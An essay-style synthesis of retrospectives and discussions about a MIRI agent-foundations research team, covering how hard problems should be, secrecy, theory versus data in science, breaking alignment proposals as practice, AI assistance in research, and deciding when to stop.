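Kwa thinks people practising a skill should choose problems they can solve at least half the time, and that the team's problems were much too hard. Gillen found this complaint odd, because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was the skill they were trying to learn. But they could have practised that skill on easier confusions. One of the hosts of the dialogue suggested designing a curriculum for it. Confusions that somebody has already resolved, such as the one about infinity, might be good exercises because students could compare their answers with a known one.

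The team also lacked experience. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. Kwa concluded that general research experience matters, especially in a field where it is hard to find a problem that is both relevant and tractable.

When the team finally discussed its work with an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa says he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main one was that the team's ideas didn't differ enough from those of other computer scientists to make easy discoveries likely. Kwa also writes that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, and that this discouraged the team from arguing with him.

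Secrecy made criticism harder to get. Soares kept most of his specific ideas from the team because he thought they might help people build more powerful AI, and the team needed his approval to pass on the ideas he did share. Members could share their own ideas, but they were trying to absorb his way of thinking, so it was hard to tell which ideas were their own. Sharing anything would have required a long discussion of where each part came from, which discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares later said that he had left decisions about sharing to Hebbar's judgement, though he may not have made that clear to everyone.

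In the comments, a team member roughly estimated the risk they were trying to avoid:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{the mindset is useful}) \times P(\text{it spreads} \mid \text{it is useful})$$

The team member put the first probability at 15%, and the second at 15% if the team was careful or 50% if it talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 2% with care and 7.5% without it. With an earlier estimate of 45% for the first probability, the risks were about 7% and 22.5%.

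The estimate depends heavily on how good the ideas are, and outside critics could have helped judge that. Kwa suggests that a team like his should work openly until it starts to get impressive results, then go private, since it is unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once. This seems sensible for specific results, but less clearly so for a general way of thinking, which is hard to take back once it has spread.

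### Von Neumann and DNA

Kwa also doubts that early conceptual work is the bottleneck in AI safety. He thinks the theory of agents is progressing too slowly and probably doesn't need to get ahead of what people know about machine learning. He thinks research on the insides of neural networks may need more data rather than more insight into existing data.

Kwa supports this with a story he heard from David Bau at a workshop. In the 1940s and 1950s, many people tried to work out from first principles how living things pass on their traits. John von Neumann designed a self-copying machine in a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change according to simple rules. He worked out that hereditary information must be digital so that errors can be corrected, but he got no further. James Watson, Francis Crick and Rosalind Franklin used X-ray images of crystals to discover the structure of DNA,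 which explained far more. Kwa suspects that intelligence may be similar.

A commenter called aysja replied that the story leaves out Erwin Schrödinger. In 1944 Schrödinger argued that the hereditary molecule must be stable, like a crystal, but can't just repeat one pattern, because then it could hold very little information. He therefore predicted an "aperiodic crystal". According to aysja, Watson and Crick both said his ideas had guided their search, at a time when many biologists expected the molecule to be a protein. Another commenter objected that DNA inside cells isn't crystalline. This criticism is fair, but Schrödinger was right to expect a stable molecule with an irregular pattern.

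aysja's other example was neuroscience, where researchers have collected finer and finer data for a century and many of them agree they still understand very little. When aysja wanted to know whether all parts of the human cortex run similar algorithms, the huge literature on its structure was almost no help, because nobody knew how structure relates to function. In aysja's view, scientists usually rely on theory to decide which facts to collect.

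Kwa accepted the point about Schrödinger. He also tentatively gave up his claim that more data would have made relativity easy to discover, since Hendrik Lorentz had worked out the key equations by 1904 without arriving at Einstein's theory. He still doubts that a cure for cancer depends on finding a unified theory, because biologists already know the basic mechanisms, which are many and varied.

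Kwa now thinks theory is the bottleneck early in a field, and experiments and engineering matter more later. AI doesn't fit this pattern well. People still don't know what an agent is, which suggests an early stage, but machine learning is already a huge field that achieves impressive results with little theory. He thinks making AI safe will need theory even if building it doesn't.

The DNA case supports a middle position. Schrödinger narrowed the search, and the X-ray images then settled the structure. Agent theorists could aim for results that experimenters can use in the same way. Richens and colleagues' theorem on world models is a small-scale example, because it gives a way to extract an agent's world model from its choices.

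### Breaking complete proposals first

Researchers can also choose exercises that give them quicker feedback. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen recommends playing Builder/Breaker on complete proposals for a useful and safe AI. He suggests that beginners break five and then do something else. Later they might break one or two of their own and some more from the literature. He thinks most people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would.

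He recommends complete proposals because people who work on one component can miss what he calls shell games. For example, someone who designs a planner may assume it will receive the right goal, while someone who designs goals assumes the planner will interpret them correctly. Each part then looks fine, but nobody has dealt with the difficulty. Barnett's team started with a similar exercise, asking how existing proposals would fail, and he thinks this work was "not entirely unsuccessful".

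Benson-Tilsen also recommends generalizing boldly from each failure. After breaking a proposal, a researcher should state a broad claim, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then look for a counterexample. In his example, someone who decides that a chess program is too simple to reveal much about minds should consider whether anything that isn't like a mind would also reveal little about them. The broad claim may well be wrong, and the five-and-ten problem counts against the one in this example. But a broad claim is easier to test than a vague sense of disappointment, and the researcher can learn from it even if it fails.

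His advice on reading seems to conflict with the team's experience. He suggests reading Yudkowsky's less mathematical work on alignment and not much more, because researchers in the field haven't managed to state its problems well. Kwa regrets that his team didn't read more. The team worked partly on AI systems that reason with symbols and wrote a logic puzzle solver from scratch, but it read only a few papers and never found out why most earlier work of this kind had failed. Gillen says that he sometimes read too little and at other times wasted time on irrelevant papers.

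The two views are compatible if researchers read for different purposes. Another field's literature can supply techniques and show which approaches have already failed, but it can't establish which question about agents matters. So it makes sense to try a problem first, and to search the literature once the problem is specific enough to look up. Gillen's experience with logical induction fits this order.

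### Using language models

Language models can now do some of this searching. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, a researcher says that a colleague tries to hand work to a model at least once a day on average. The models are most useful for finding known facts relevant to a problem. They often write useful code and occasionally complete a proof that is conceptually simple but technically dense. For anything novel, the researcher found them "almost always useless" because they produced relevant-sounding sentences that made no sense.

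The researcher later added that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had greatly sped up the pair's coding and could run simple tests of their ideas, though its taste was mediocre. When someone asked about the newer models Fable and Sol, one person replied that they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but it was too early to judge them on novel work.

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, reposted in October 2026 by LessWrong.ru's feed *Сборщик RSS-лент*, studies players who don't trust their future selves to carry out a threat. The author credits AI with substantial help with the mathematics, but is still unsure what it should mean for such a player to be "coherent" and offers only a tentative definition.

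In both accounts, the models helped most with work that people can check, such as proofs and programs. Choosing a definition still took human judgement. Two reports are thin evidence, and the models are changing quickly. Even so, faster proofs and tests should help researchers find out sooner that a definition doesn't work.

### When to stop

Setting a date to stop isn't enough. *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI* is by someone who spent a year on a MIRI project that ended in September, apparently the same one. The author then tried to work out whether MIRI was right that only its kind of research could make AI safe, and planned to stop and re-evaluate at the end of the month. On that date the author still had no answer but seemed close to one, so carried on without setting another date. Over the next two months, the author got less and less done and avoided other people out of embarrassment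 at the lack of progress.

The date failed because the author hadn't decided what to do if the question was still open. *Retrospective* suggests a limit on effort as a remedy. It is good practice to be able to explain a view as well as its supporters do before rejecting it, but after some amount of effort a researcher has to be willing to conclude that the view is nonsense or deliberately obscure, and move on. Otherwise they can only accept the view or investigate it forever.

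The author recovered by applying for any training available and went to London to learn machine learning engineering. Explaining half-formed ideas to new people there clarified them, and a weekend of programming with another researcher turned one of them into an experiment. The experiment was also relevant to the original question of whether to do MIRI's kind of research. Later, while leading a research project, the author overcorrected and avoided anything that felt like sitting down to think, so some of the project's work continued on broken assumptions. The author now tries to replace "think about X" with a more specific question that a decision depends on.

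Gillen judges whether to continue by how excited he still is after imagining how outsiders would see the work and arguing with people who disagree. This is better than relying on enthusiasm alone, but someone who always feels close to an answer could pass the test for years. His other plan, which is easier to check, is to find out how good he is at this kind of work by trying similar but more tractable problems, such as toy environments where an agent's goal is hard to observe. If he fails at those, he has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on his enthusiasm.

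Benson-Tilsen thinks the obvious way to test newcomers is to pay them for one to four years of investigation from scratch, which he admits is expensive. He has suggested a cheaper version to about ten people, in which they take another job, spend five hours a week on original research, and do more only if they make progress. He doesn't know whether it has worked for anyone, except perhaps a few people who went on to MIRI, including himself. He suspects that most people adopt their employer's opinions instead.

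He also advises researchers to feel free to say that the work demands too much of them. He considers this much healthier than taking a loosely related job and pretending that it addresses the hard problem. Kwa similarly thinks it can be reasonable to give up on a problem and try a different angle. Sometimes a problem is too hard for now because nobody knows which simplifying assumptions to make.

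Organizations also have to decide when to stop. By 2024 MIRI was turning from technical research towards policy and outreach. In the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one reader welcomed the change because they thought technical work was very unlikely to keep up with the pace of AI development. The reader also wondered whether staff probably hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could make the switch.
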